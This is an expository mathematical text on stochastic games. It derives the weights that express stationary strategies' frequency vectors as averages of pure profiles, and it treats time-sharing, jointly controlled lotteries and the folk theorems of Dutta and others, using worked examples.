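The weight of an action profile is proportional to its probability times the expected return time after it, as with the earlier weights of 9/19 and 10/19 on LL and RL.

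### The weights in the two-state example

Suppose player 1 chooses L and R with equal probability and player 2 always chooses R. Randomisation occurs only in state 1, so we need the expected return times to state 1. Each stay in state 2 lasts 10 stages on average, because play leaves with probability 1/10 at each stage. After L, play moves to state 2 with probability 9/10, so the expected return time is 1 + (9/10) · 10 = 10. After R, it is 1 + (1/10) · 10 = 2.

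The weights on LR and RR are therefore 10/12 = 5/6 and 2/12 = 1/6, and the frequency vector is

(5/6) · (1/10, 0, 0, 9/10) + (1/6) · (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) = (1/12, 1/12, 0, 5/6).

The vector gives L and R the same frequency in state 1, as it should. Weights of 1/2 and 1/2 would give (1/20, 1/4, 0, 7/10), in which player 1 chooses R five times as often as L. To achieve that vector, player 1 would have to choose L with probability 1/6.

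If both players choose L and R with equal probability, the induction takes two steps. The first removes player 1's randomisation while player 2 still randomises. The second removes player 2's randomisation separately for each of player 1's actions.

| State | Other player's behaviour | Return time after L | Return time after R | Weights on L and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 randomises equally | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
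| 2 | Player 1 always chooses L | 2 | 10/9 | 9/14 and 5/14 |
| 2 | Player 1 always chooses R | 10 | 2 | 5/6 and 1/6 |

Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.45 for LL, 0.25 for LR, 0.25 for RL and 0.05 for RR. The weighted average of their four vectors is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which is the vector of the randomised profile.

### When play may never return

The cycle argument fails if play can leave s forever. Let φ(a) be the probability that play never returns to s after the players choose a there. In a finite game with stationary strategies, the expected return time is infinite exactly when φ(a) is positive. If φ(a) > 0 for some a that τ plays with positive probability, play under τ eventually stops returning to s, so s has frequency 0.

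What matters then is which action profile the players choose at the last visit. At each visit, they choose a and never return with probability τ(a | s) · φ(a). The probability that the last visit ends with a is therefore

w(a) = τ(a | s) · φ(a) / Σ τ(b | s) · φ(b), with the sum over all action profiles b.

After that last choice of a, play under τ has the same long-run frequencies as play under τ[a] after the last visit to s. So ρ is again the sum of w(a) · ρ[a], now over the action profiles a with φ(a) > 0.

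In the June 2018 preprint of his paper, Solan gives weights for this case that leave out φ(a). They are proportional to τ(a | s) alone, over all action profiles with infinite expected return time. These weights can be wrong. Suppose, for example, that in state s, action a leads to an absorbing state X with probability 1/2 and otherwise keeps play in s, while action b leads immediately to another absorbing state Y. The player chooses a and b with equal probability.

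Each time play is in s, it moves to X with probability 1/4, moves to Y with probability 1/2, and stays with probability 1/4. It therefore ends up in X with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. A player who always chose a would end up in X for certain, and one who always chose b would end up in Y. Both expected return times are infinite, so the printed formula gives each action weight 1/2, and hence gives probability 1/2 of ending up in X. With φ(a) = 1/2 and φ(b) = 1, the corrected weights are 1/3 and 2/3, which match the actual probabilities of ending up in X and Y.

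The theorem still holds because the induction only requires that ρ be some weighted average of the vectors ρ[a], and the corrected weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The proof with the separating hyperplane does not use these weights.

### Starting from another state

If play starts in a state other than s, the weights stay the same. Let h be the probability that play ever reaches s. This probability does not depend on what the players would do in s, and neither does the course of play if it never reaches s. Let κ be the expected frequency vector in that event. Then the vectors of τ and τ[a] from the actual initial state are

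(1 − h)κ + hρ and (1 − h)κ + hρ[a],

where ρ and ρ[a] still refer to play that starts in s. Since ρ is the average of the vectors ρ[a] with weights w(a), the first vector is the average of the second ones with the same weights.

We can see this in the last example if we add an initial state from which play moves to s with probability 1/4 and to a third absorbing state Z with probability 3/4. If the player always chooses a in s, play ends in Z with probability 3/4 and in X with probability 1/4. If the player always chooses b, Y replaces X. Averaging these two distributions with weights 1/3 and 2/3 gives probabilities of 3/4 for Z, 1/12 for X and 1/6 for Y, the same as for a player who chooses a and b with equal probability.

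The return times must count the stages from one visit to s to the next, even if play starts elsewhere. Solan's preprint instead defines e(a) as the expected index of the first stage, from stage 2 onwards, at which play is in s. If play starts in s at stage 1, this index is one more than the return time. In the first calculation for the two-state example, it would be 11 after L and 3 after R, so the weights would be 11/14 and 3/14 instead of the correct 5/6 and 1/6. If play starts in state 2, the index is 11 for both actions, because player 1's action has no effect before play first reaches state 1. The weights would then be 1/2 and 1/2.

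### One formula for discounted play

Discounting covers both cases with a single formula. For play with a given initial state or distribution, let v(a) be the expected discounted number of visits to s under τ[a], where a visit at stage n counts as δⁿ⁻¹. Denardo and colleagues prove that if play under τ reaches s with positive probability, the only weights that work for the discounted frequencies are

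w_δ(a) = [τ(a | s)/v(a)] / Σ [τ(b | s)/v(b)], with the sum over all action profiles b.

No other weights are possible, because τ[a] is the only strategy in the average that ever plays a in s. Its weight times v(a) must therefore equal the expected discounted number of times that τ plays a in s, which is proportional to τ(a | s).

As δ tends to 1, the formula yields the two sets of weights derived above. Suppose play starts in s, and let T be the random number of stages until it returns after a, with δᵀ counted as 0 if it never does. Each return starts the same process again, discounted by δᵀ, so v(a) = 1 + E[δᵀ] · v(a), and therefore

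1/v(a) = 1 − E[δᵀ].

This tends to φ(a) as δ tends to 1. If φ(a) = 0, it shrinks to zero like (1 − δ) · e(a). So if play may never return after some action profiles, only those profiles keep positive weight in the limit, in proportion to τ(a | s) · φ(a). If play always returns, the factor 1 − δ cancels and the weights become proportional to τ(a | s) · e(a). Since discounted frequencies converge to long-run frequencies for every fixed stationary strategy, this gives another proof of both formulas.

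In the two-state example, suppose player 1 randomises equally and player 2 plays R. The discounted weights at δ = 0.99 are then about 0.828 and 0.172, close to the limits 5/6 and 1/6. If play starts in state 2, v(L) and v(R) are both smaller by the same factor, which cancels, so the weights stay the same.

### How many pure profiles are needed?

The average in the theorem may involve many pure stationary profiles, but it can always be replaced by one that uses only a few. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. The kite in the two-state example is two-dimensional, so three profiles are always enough there. Two are enough for (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which is halfway between the vectors of LL and RR, although the induction gave positive weight to all four profiles.

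For discounted frequencies, Denardo and colleagues bound the number of pure stationary strategies needed in the weighted average. The bound is the number of state-action pairs that occur with positive frequency, minus the number of states that play visits, plus 1, so it depends on how much the strategy randomises. We can order these pure strategies so that each differs from the next in only one state, though some may have weight 0.

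The algorithm chooses a pure stationary strategy that uses only actions with positive frequency. It gives this strategy the largest weight for which subtracting the strategy's weighted frequencies leaves no frequency negative. The subtraction reduces at least one action's frequency to zero. The algorithm then switches to another action in that state and repeats the procedure with the remaining frequencies.

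The same procedure works for the long-run frequencies (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) in the two-state example. The first profile, LR, can have weight at most (1/4)/(9/10) = 5/18, which uses up R in state 2. Switching player 2 to L gives LL, which can have weight at most 4/9, which uses up L in state 1. Switching player 1 to R gives RL, which takes the remaining weight of 5/18. The procedure therefore uses three profiles, the most that the bound of 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 allows.

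Payoff vectors have one entry per player, so every achievable payoff vector is a weighted average of the payoff vectors of at most |I| + 1 pure stationary profiles, where |I| is the number of players. Solan notes that |I| profiles are enough to give every player at least the payoff in a given achievable vector, because we can raise every player's payoff by the same amount until the vector reaches the boundary of the achievable set, where each face has at most |I| − 1 dimensions.

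Linear constraints can also increase the number of profiles a lottery needs. For a single decision maker who maximises a discounted reward subject to K such constraints, Denardo and colleagues show that some lottery over at most K + 1 pure stationary strategies is optimal, provided some strategy meets the constraints. For long-run averages, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* uses the Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, a linear programming method that describes a polytope by its corners and generates them only as needed, which avoids listing all |A|^|S| pure stationary profiles. The method also works when some stationary strategies have several irreducible sets, a case that earlier methods for constrained problems did not cover.

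These lotteries match the frequencies only in expectation. In the two-state example, one lottery selects LR with probability 5/6 and RR with probability 1/6. The realised share of state 1 tends to 1/10 if LR is selected and to 1/2 if RR is selected. If player 1 instead randomises equally at every visit to state 1 and player 2 always chooses R, the share tends to 1/6 in almost every play.

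## Can players reach a mixture of two profiles without a common lottery?

The convexity proof uses a lottery whose result every player knows. Players in a strategy profile randomise independently, so they have no such lottery. If play can always return to earlier states, they can get as close to the mixture as they like by alternating between the profiles in long blocks, which is called *time-sharing*. If an early choice is final, they cannot alternate and may be unable to reach the mixture.

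### Switching between profiles

Let C be a communicating set, so the players can steer play from any state in C to any other without leaving C. Suppose they want to mix K frequency vectors ρ₁, …, ρ_K with positive weights β₁, …, β_K that add up to 1. Each vector ρₖ comes from a stationary profile xₖ whose play stays in an irreducible set Dₖ inside C. In the construction of Solan, the players choose a small number η > 0, start with k = 1, and repeat these steps:

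1. While play is outside Dₖ, they follow a pure stationary profile that leads to Dₖ without leaving C.
2. Once play is in Dₖ, they play xₖ. After each stage, they stop with probability η/βₖ and otherwise continue.
3. When they stop, they increase k by 1, or go back to k = 1 after the last profile, and return to step 1.

The players spend βₖ/η stages on average in step 2 with profile xₖ, so each profile gets time in proportion to its weight. A round contains 1/η such stages on average. If M is the longest expected travel time to any of the sets from any state in C, a round also contains at most KM stages of travel on average. M does not depend on η, so the share of time spent on travel is at most ηKM, which tends to 0 as η does.

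Each phase must also be long enough for the frequencies within it to settle. After every stage of phase k, the players stop with probability η/βₖ, so the n-th stage takes place with probability (1 − η/βₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected frequencies in the phase therefore equal the discounted occupation measure of xₖ for the discount factor 1 − η/βₖ. As η tends to 0, this measure converges to ρₖ, and the frequency vector of the whole strategy converges to β₁ρ₁ + … + β_Kρ_K.

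In the switching example, the player can use this method to split time equally between staying in state 1 and staying in state 2. With η = 1/100, each stay lasts 50 stages on average, and each trip takes one stage. A round has 102 stages on average, so staying in each state has frequency 50/102, or about 0.490, and travel takes up about 2 per cent of the time. With η = 1/1,000, travel takes up about 0.2 per cent.

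When all states communicate, the players can approximate every achievable vector in this way, because each is an average of the vectors of pure stationary profiles. With a single decision maker, this requires no coordination. For example, *Dynamic Server Allocation over Time Varying Channels with Switchover Delay* (2012) uses time-sharing to obtain mixtures for a server that moves between queues.

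### A mixture in the two-state example

The earlier mixture in the two-state example puts weight 5/14 on LR and 9/14 on RR. Under each profile, the two states form one irreducible set, so the players never need to move to another set of states when they switch profiles. Suppose they play LR for 5m stages, then RR for 9m stages, and repeat. As m grows, their frequency vector approaches that of the mixture, (1/28, 9/28, 0, 18/28), and their average payoffs approach (55/28, 1).

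For any fixed m, the payoffs differ slightly from this limit. After a block of LR, play is in state 2 with probability 9/10, and under RR this probability falls only gradually to 1/2. The RR block therefore spends about 2 fewer stages in state 1 than the long-run share of 1/2 would give. The next LR block spends about 0.4 more stages there than the long-run share of 1/10 would give. Averaging the expected payoffs over a round gives the following values.

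| m | Stages per round | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2.286 | 0.654 |
| 10 | 140 | 2.001 | 0.960 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1.968 | 0.996 |
| limit | – | 1.964 | 1 |

With fixed blocks, player 2 gets slightly less than the min-max value of 1. The players can reach the limit exactly by using growing blocks, as described earlier, with m = 1 in the first round, m = 2 in the second, and so on.

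The players could also use the stationary profile found earlier, which has the same frequency vector. Time-sharing is more useful when several players act in the same state, as in the earlier one-state game where two players each choose between A and B.

### How many profiles do the players need?

As noted earlier, Carathéodory's theorem limits the number of profiles in the rotation to |I| + 1, or to |I| if the players only want to receive at least the target. To see how they can drop surplus profiles, suppose a target payoff vector is a weighted average of more than d + 1 vectors v₁, v₂, … in d dimensions. Then there are numbers cₖ, not all zero, such that

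Σ cₖ = 0 and Σ cₖvₖ = 0, with the sums over k,

because these are d + 1 linear equations with more than d + 1 unknowns. Changing each weight from βₖ to βₖ − tcₖ leaves both the total weight and the average unchanged. If we increase t from 0 until a weight first reaches zero, we can drop that vector. We repeat this until at most d + 1 vectors remain. For payoff vectors, d is the number of players.

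In the two-state example, the payoff vector (1.56, 1.02) is the average of the payoffs from LL, LR and RR with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. No mixture of two of the four pure stationary profiles gives this vector. But moving LL's weight to RR raises both players' payoffs by 0.2, to (1.76, 1.22), and leaves a mixture of only LR and RR.

The number of profiles also determines how much memory the players need, because each player's automaton must track the current profile and state of the game. K profiles therefore require K × |C| internal states. Solan's bound is |C| × |I| internal states for a payoff of at least the target, up to an arbitrarily small error, and |C| × (|I| + 1) for the target itself. In the two-state example, the first bound is four internal states per player. Even with |I| + 1 profiles, the construction generally only approaches the target as η tends to 0, because travel and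 settling take some time for any fixed η.

### Keeping the players in step

All players see the state, so they know when play has arrived in Dₖ. But they also need to know when to move on to the next profile. Solan describes the construction with a single index k for all players, while each player has a separate automaton that can make random transitions. If the automata switched profiles independently, the players would soon follow different profiles.

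Suppose the players in the A-or-B game want to alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), and each privately switches actions with probability 1/100 after every stage. When someone first switches, the probability that both switch together is only

(1/100)² / (1 − (99/100)²), or about 0.5 per cent.

Each of the four action profiles has long-run frequency 1/4, however small the switching probability is. Longer blocks don't help, because the players also stay in the two unwanted profiles for longer at a time.

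In the two-state example, an even mixture of LR and RL gives each player 1.45. If the players switch independently, long blocks give equal weight to LL, LR, RL and RR, and each player gets only 1.35. The players can reach a mixture of LR and RR without a common lottery, because player 2 always chooses R and player 1 can decide privately when to switch.

Players can switch profiles at the same time without a common lottery by agreeing on block lengths in advance and counting stages. A random draw that everyone observes after each stage would also coordinate them, but it would itself be a common lottery. Counting stages needs no randomness, but it requires larger automata. To alternate between LR and RL in blocks of 100 stages, each player uses 2 profiles × 100 stages × 2 states = 400 internal states instead of four. Each player's average payoff is then 1.446, close to the target of 1.45.

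The players can also use a visible action as a signal. In the A-or-B game, suppose both players repeat the same action, but at each stage player 1 plays the other action with probability 1/100. When that happens, both players switch to that other action from the next stage. The action profiles (A, A) and (B, B) then have frequency 0.495 each, and the two mismatched profiles have frequency 0.005 each. Each player needs only two internal states. This works because player 1's private randomisation becomes public as soon as player 1 acts. It requires a signalling action that doesn't take play somewhere from which the players cannot return.

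### Time-sharing with discounting

If the players discount future payoffs, long blocks give too much weight to whichever profile comes first. In a repeated game, they can avoid this by switching more often. Suppose they want to mix K action profiles with given weights and the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/K. At least one profile has weight 1/K or more, which is at least 1 − δ, the weight of the first stage. They play this profile first, subtract 1 − δ from its weight, and then divide all the weights by δ. The new weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the players can repeat the procedure at every stage, and the discounted frequencies match the target exactly.

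For example, if δ = 0.9 and the players want to give equal discounted weight to (A, A) and (B, B), they can begin with AA, BB, BB, AA, BB, AA, AA, BB. Fudenberg and Maskin show in *The Dispensability of Public Randomization* that sufficiently patient players in repeated games do not need public lotteries in equilibrium either.

### When the first choice is final

Time-sharing fails if the players cannot reverse their first choice. Consider a game in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R at the first stage. Play then moves to one of three absorbing states:

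| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses T | X | Z |
| Player 1 chooses B | Z | Y |

The players can reach X for certain by choosing (T, L), or Y by choosing (B, R). To reach an even mixture of the two, they must avoid Z. Suppose player 1 chooses T with probability p and player 2 independently chooses L with probability r. The probability of Z is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r.

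Both terms are non-negative, so their sum is 0 only if both are 0. That requires p = r = 1, which leads to X, or p = r = 0, which leads to Y. So the players cannot mix X and Y without some chance of Z. The set of frequency vectors for strategy profiles contains the vectors for X and Y but no point between them, so it is not convex.

The players cannot even come close to the even mixture. Let x = pr and y = (1 − p)(1 − r) be the probabilities of X and Y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

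√x + √y ≤ 1.

If X and Y are equally likely, each therefore has probability at most 1/4, and Z has probability at least 1/2. If the players limit the probability of Z to 1 per cent, the less likely of X and Y has probability at most about 1 in 40,000.

Suppose that at every stage X gives payoffs of (2, 1), Y gives (1, 2) and Z gives (0, 0). An even mixture of X and Y would give each player 1.5. If the players choose independently, the highest equal payoff they can get is 0.75 each, which is less than either player would get from always going to X or always going to Y.

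The difficulty also arises in one-shot games, where independent choices rule out some mixtures of outcomes. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that any one-shot game can be the first period of a stochastic game with an absorbing state. The payoff of a single stage does not affect a long-run average, but the first choice in the game with X, Y and Z does, because it determines the payoffs at all later stages.

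### A public lottery before play

If the players see a fair coin toss before stage 1, they can choose (T, L) after heads and (B, R) after tails. They then reach X and Y with probability 1/2 each and never reach Z. With a lottery that can have any odds and any number of outcomes, they can achieve every frequency vector that correlated strategies can.

*Stochastic Games with Hidden States* (Yamamoto, 2015) assumes a public random draw at the end of every period. In the game with X, Y and Z, the first draw would come too late, after the players had made their first choices. This one-stage delay does not matter for Yamamoto's folk theorem, which concerns games in which patient players can recover from early choices.

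Shared randomness may also be unavailable. *Dicey Games* (2026) studies players who share only some of their sources of randomness, because it is rarely realistic for everyone to have access to a common source. It also notes that shared randomness can reduce privacy and create unintended communication channels.

### Jointly controlled lotteries

The players can create their own public lottery if they have time before the irreversible choice. Suppose the game with X, Y and Z has an extra stage at the start, in which each player chooses between two actions that do not affect the next state. Player 1 can then toss a private coin and reveal the result by playing one action for heads and the other for tails. The players then play (T, L) after heads and (B, R) after tails.

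With this extra stage, the players can reach every distribution over X, Y and Z. If x and y are the desired probabilities of X and Y, and at least one is positive, player 1 signals "X" with probability x/(x + y) and "Y" otherwise. After "X", player 1 chooses T, and player 2 chooses L with probability x + y, so they reach X with that probability and Z otherwise. After "Y", player 1 chooses B, and player 2 chooses R with probability x + y. The set that strategy profiles can achieve in the longer game is therefore convex.

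But player 1 receives more in X than in Y and could always signal "X". Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns solved this problem in the 1960s with the *jointly controlled lottery*. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the basic version. Each player chooses one of two actions with equal probability, and both choose at the same time:

| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
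|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first action | X | Y |
| Player 1's second action | Y | X |

The entries show which state the players will aim for at the next stage. If player 2 randomises equally, X and Y each have probability 1/2 whatever player 1 does. The same holds if player 1 randomises equally, whatever player 2 does, so neither can bias the result alone. They must choose simultaneously, because a player who saw the other's action first could choose the result. The players in the two-state example could not use this procedure, since only one acts at a time.

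For other odds, the players can repeat the fair lottery and use a binary expansion, as Renault suggests. Suppose they want X to have probability 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. They generate random binary digits until one differs from the corresponding digit of 1/3, then choose X if that random digit is 0 and Y if it is 1. Each digit differs with probability 1/2, so they need two digits on average. If they generate at most ten digits, the probability of X is within 1/1,000 of 1/3.

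As Renault notes, these early stages do not affect long-run average payoffs. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) uses jointly controlled lotteries between a player's best and worst equilibria to give that player any expected payoff in between.

### Lotteries with biased choices

Sometimes the players have harmless actions but cannot choose them with equal probability, because the rest of their plan requires different probabilities. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) constructs lotteries for this case. After each stage, the players add a score to a running total. Suppose each player has two actions, and player 1 plans to choose the first with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.8. The scores are then as follows.

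| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first action | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Player 1's second action | 0.18 | −0.72 |

If player 1 follows the plan, the expected score is 0 whatever player 2 does. It is 0.9 · (−0.02) + 0.1 · 0.18 = 0 if player 2 chooses the first action, and 0.9 · 0.08 + 0.1 · (−0.72) = 0 if player 2 chooses the second. Likewise, if player 2 follows the plan, player 1 cannot change the expected score.

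The players stop when the sum of the squared scores reaches a fixed bound. If the bound is large, the total score divided by the square root of the bound has approximately a standard normal distribution, even if one player deviates. For an even lottery, the players choose one option if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. For other odds, they use a cutoff other than zero. This gives approximately the right probabilities within a limited number of stages. A second procedure gives them exactly but may take arbitrarily long. A player who deviates cannot raise the probability of any outcome. They can only keep the procedure from ending, and then the players can tell from the history who is responsible.

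Solan and colleagues apply the first procedure to *quitting games*, in which play effectively ends as soon as one player quits. Earlier work had shown that such games have approximate equilibria if the players see a public random signal at every stage. If at least two players each have at least two ways to continue, the players can replace the signal with a jointly controlled lottery. They divide play into blocks, hold one lottery over all but the last stage of each block, and use its result to decide who may quit in the last stage. If every player has only one way to continue, nobody can send a visible signal without ending the game.

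### Assuming a convex set

Hörner and colleagues instead make the feasible set convex by defining it as the convex hull of the payoffs that the players can attain. Fudenberg and Yamamoto use the attainable payoffs themselves. For very patient players, the two definitions agree in the irreducible games that Fudenberg and Yamamoto study, because all states communicate there and players can attain mixtures of payoffs by alternating between profiles over time.

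In the game with X, Y and Z, the definitions differ. The convex hull contains (1.5, 1.5), but no strategy profile attains it, so taking the hull has the same effect as adding a public lottery before play. The folk theorem of Hörner and colleagues still includes no unattainable payoffs, because it considers only payoff vectors that are feasible from every initial state. No vector qualifies in this game, since play that starts in X always gives (2, 1) and play that starts in Y always gives (1, 2).

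*Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) instead adds a device that sends each player a private signal before every stage, including the first. With such devices, the set of equilibrium payoffs is convex even if play is irreversible. In the game with X, Y and Z, the device could tell both players at the start whether to aim for X or Y. If there are finitely many actions and at least four players, the players can replace the device by sending each other private messages.

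## How does the folk theorem use convexity when the starting state does not matter?

If play can always return to earlier states, the players can use time-sharing to get as close as they like to any payoff vector in a convex set. A folk theorem must also show that no player gains by deviating from the time-sharing schedule. Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) proves this for games in which the initial state has no lasting effect on the payoffs that patient players can reach or enforce.

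### Dutta's theorem

Let F(s) be the convex hull of the long-run average payoff vectors that the players can attain from state s, and let mᵢ(s) be the limit of player i's min-max value as δ tends to 1. As Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, restates them, Dutta's assumptions are:

- F(s) is the same set F for every state s;
- mᵢ(s) is the same number mᵢ for every state s;
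- F has as many dimensions as there are players (*full dimensionality*).

Both papers also let the players observe a public random draw. For any vector v in F that gives every player i more than mᵢ, if the players are patient enough, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives them payoffs arbitrarily close to v from every initial state. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if it remains an equilibrium after every history, including those in which a player has deviated.

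With only one state, the first two assumptions always hold, and the theorem reduces to the folk theorem for repeated games. When there are several states, a player can also deviate to move play to a better state. The first two assumptions make this unattractive for patient players, because the feasible payoffs and the min-max values are the same in every state the deviation could lead to. Without these assumptions, punishment may fail. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) notes that a punishment works only if the deviator's min-max value in the state where the punishment begins is not much higher than the payoff from conforming.

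The second assumption does not follow from the first. Suppose the switching example has two players, and the state changes only if both agree. Player 1 earns 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. The states communicate, so the feasible payoffs are the same from either state. But player 1 can refuse to leave state 1, and player 2 can refuse to leave state 2. Player 1's min-max value is therefore 2 from state 1 and −2 from state 2.

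### Irreducible games

Irreducibility rules out such vetoes. Hörner and colleagues call a game irreducible if all states form one irreducible set under every pure stationary profile. Each such profile then has the same long-run frequencies from every initial state. These profiles generate the whole feasible set, so that set is also the same from every initial state.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto call a stochastic game irreducible if no single player can prevent the others from moving play from any state to any other. More precisely, for each player i and each pair of states, there is a path from the first state to the second along which the other players can give every step positive probability, whatever player i does. If the others choose all their actions with equal probability, play reaches the second state within |S| stages with at least some probability p > 0, so the expected travel time is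 at most |S|/p.

This bounds the effect of the initial state on the min-max value. The other players can steer play to the state where player i's min-max value is lowest and start the punishment there. If stage payoffs lie in an interval of length M, the delay raises player i's discounted payoff by at most (1 − δ) · M · |S|/p, which tends to 0 as δ tends to 1. In the two-state example, play leaves each state with probability at least 1/10 per stage, so reaching the other state takes at most 10 stages on average. With M = 3, this means the discounted min-max values from the two states can differ by at most 30(1 − δ), though in this example both equal 1.

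Irreducibility is sufficient but not necessary for the initial state not to matter. Hörner and colleagues point out that it is enough if play can reach some particular state from every other state under every stationary profile. They also mention games in which two players alternate moves and the state records the last action. In these games, a player who always repeats the same action keeps play away from some states forever, but the limiting set of equilibrium payoffs is still the same from every initial state.

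### A proof for long-run average payoffs

The main argument is easiest to see with long-run average payoffs, because the payoffs from any finite number of stages do not affect the average. In an irreducible game (in the sense of Hörner and colleagues) with perfect observation, let v be a feasible vector with vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every player i. Then from every initial state, some Nash equilibrium gives the players exactly v.

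By the convex-hull theorem, v is a weighted average of the payoff vectors of some pure stationary profiles x₁, …, x_K, with weights β₁, …, β_K. In each round m = 1, 2, 3, …, the players follow x₁ for about mβ₁ stages, then x₂ for about mβ₂ stages, and so on through x_K. As explained earlier, such growing blocks make the realised frequencies converge to the target with probability one, so player i's realised average payoff converges to vᵢ.

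The block lengths are fixed in advance and the profiles are pure, so each player has exactly one prescribed action after every history on the schedule. If player i alone chooses a different action, everyone sees it at the end of the stage, and the others punish player i forever from the next stage on. If several players deviate at the same stage, everyone ignores the deviations.

For every δ, the other players can punish player i with stationary strategies that hold i's discounted payoff to the min-max value from every initial state. Along some sequence of discount factors tending to 1, these strategies converge to a limit x₋ᵢ. If player i responds with a pure stationary strategy y, the discounted frequencies satisfy the discounted balance equations, which become the ordinary balance equations as δ tends to 1. Since the game is irreducible, y and x₋ᵢ have only one invariant distribution,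 so the discounted frequencies converge to the long-run frequencies of y against x₋ᵢ. Player i's average payoff from y is therefore at most mᵢ. The same bound holds for every other response, because some pure stationary response is optimal against stationary opponents.

We also need a bound for finite stretches of punishment. Player i now faces a one-player game, and the *average cost optimality equation* of dynamic programming provides a number h(s) for each state such that, for every action aᵢ,

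uᵢ(s, aᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + Σ q(s′ | s, aᵢ, x₋ᵢ) · h(s′) ≤ mᵢ + h(s), with the sum over s′.

Here uᵢ and q are expected values over the others' random choices. The number h(s) measures how favourable it is to start in s. Summing the inequality over n stages of punishment shows that player i's expected total payoff in those stages is at most nmᵢ + K, where K is the difference between the largest and smallest h(s). Hörner and colleagues derive the optimality equation as the one-player case of their results.

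**No profitable deviation.** Suppose player i first deviates at stage T, which may be random or infinite, and let τ be the smaller of T and N. Player i's expected total payoff over the first N stages is at most

vᵢ · E[τ] + mᵢ · E[N − τ] + C + e(N).

The constant C covers the deviation itself and the constant K from the punishment. The term e(N) is the expected largest gap, over all n ≤ N, between the total payoff after n stages on the schedule and nvᵢ. It is needed because a player may wait for a lucky run before deviating. Because the average payoff on the schedule converges to vᵢ with probability one, e(N)/N tends to 0. Since mᵢ ≤ vᵢ, the whole expression is at most Nvᵢ + C + e(N). Dividing by N shows that the deviation gives player i a long-run average of at most vᵢ, even when that average is measured by its upper limit.

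Permanent punishment may hurt the punishers too, so this equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* describes a remedy, due to Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein, for repeated games without discounting. The other players punish a deviator only long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, then return to the schedule. Anyone who refuses to join in is punished next. A finite punishment does not affect the punishers' long-run averages, so they are willing to carry it out.

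### Why the profiles must be pure

The detection step relies on the corners of the achievable set coming from pure profiles. A randomised stationary profile may have the same frequency vector as the schedule, but a player using it can change the probabilities without any single action revealing the change.

In the two-state example, the payoff vector (1.825, 1.15) puts weight 3/4 on RR and 1/4 on LR. Its frequency vector, in the order (1L, 1R, 2L, 2R), is (0.025, 0.375, 0, 0.6). The players could achieve these payoffs with a stationary profile in which player 2 always chooses R and player 1 chooses L with probability 1/16 in state 1. But if player 1 secretly raised this probability to 0.08, player 1's average payoff would rise to 1.894 and player 2's would fall to 1.076.

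Player 2 would see only occasional Ls, as agreed. After about 770 visits to state 1, or roughly 2,000 stages, the difference between the two probabilities would be twice the standard error of the observed frequency. A test at that point would still sometimes lead to punishment of an honest player 1 and sometimes fail to detect a dishonest one.

The players can avoid the problem by counting visits instead of choosing at random. Suppose player 1 chooses L at every sixteenth visit to state 1 and R at all the others. With the return times found earlier, 10 stages after L and 2 after R, sixteen visits take 10 + 15 · 2 = 40 stages on average. L in state 1 then has frequency 1/40 and R has frequency 15/40, as required. Everyone can count the visits, so they can see any deviation immediately.

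### What discounting adds

The first step in the discounted case is to show that the set of feasible payoffs is close to F when δ is close to 1. For every δ, this set is the convex hull of the payoff vectors from pure stationary profiles, just as it is for long-run averages. There are finitely many such profiles, and the discounted payoff vector of each converges as δ tends to 1, so the convex hull converges too.

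Discounting also limits the length of the blocks. With long-run averages, a player at the start of a bad block still expects vᵢ, because the block is finite. With discounting, the payoff from conforming has to exceed the payoff from deviating at every stage, so no bad block can be long compared with 1/(1 − δ) stages. Blocks that keep growing eventually become too long for any δ below 1. The block lengths must therefore be fixed first, and δ must then be close enough to 1. For repeated games, *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) uses a theorem of Dasgupta and Ghosh that provides sequences of action profiles with the desired payoffs and continuation payoffs that stay within given bounds.

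The last difficulty is to motivate the punishers. With discounting, even a finite punishment is costly to those who carry it out, and the threat of punishing anyone who refuses may require ever harsher punishments. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this for repeated games with rewards, and Hörner and colleagues describe Dutta's proof as an extension of their ideas. Marlats uses the same structure:

1. The players follow the schedule until some player i deviates.
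2. The others hold player i to the min-max value for L stages.
3. The players then switch to a new schedule with payoff vector wⁱ, which gives player i more than mᵢ but less than vᵢ.
4. If player j deviates during step 2 or 3, the players return to step 2 with j as the target.

The vectors are chosen so that each player j ≠ i gets more under wⁱ than under wʲ. A punisher j who deviates can gain at most M per stage for about L stages, but then receives wʲ instead of wⁱ forever. With L fixed, the weight of the temporary gain tends to 0 as δ tends to 1, while the permanent loss does not shrink. For player i, L must be large enough that the loss from receiving mᵢ instead of wⁱᵢ for L stages exceeds the gain from any single deviation.

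With several states, player i might also deviate to influence the state in which step 3 begins. Marlats uses a lemma of Dutta's to choose schedules for step 3 that give player i the same payoff from every initial state.

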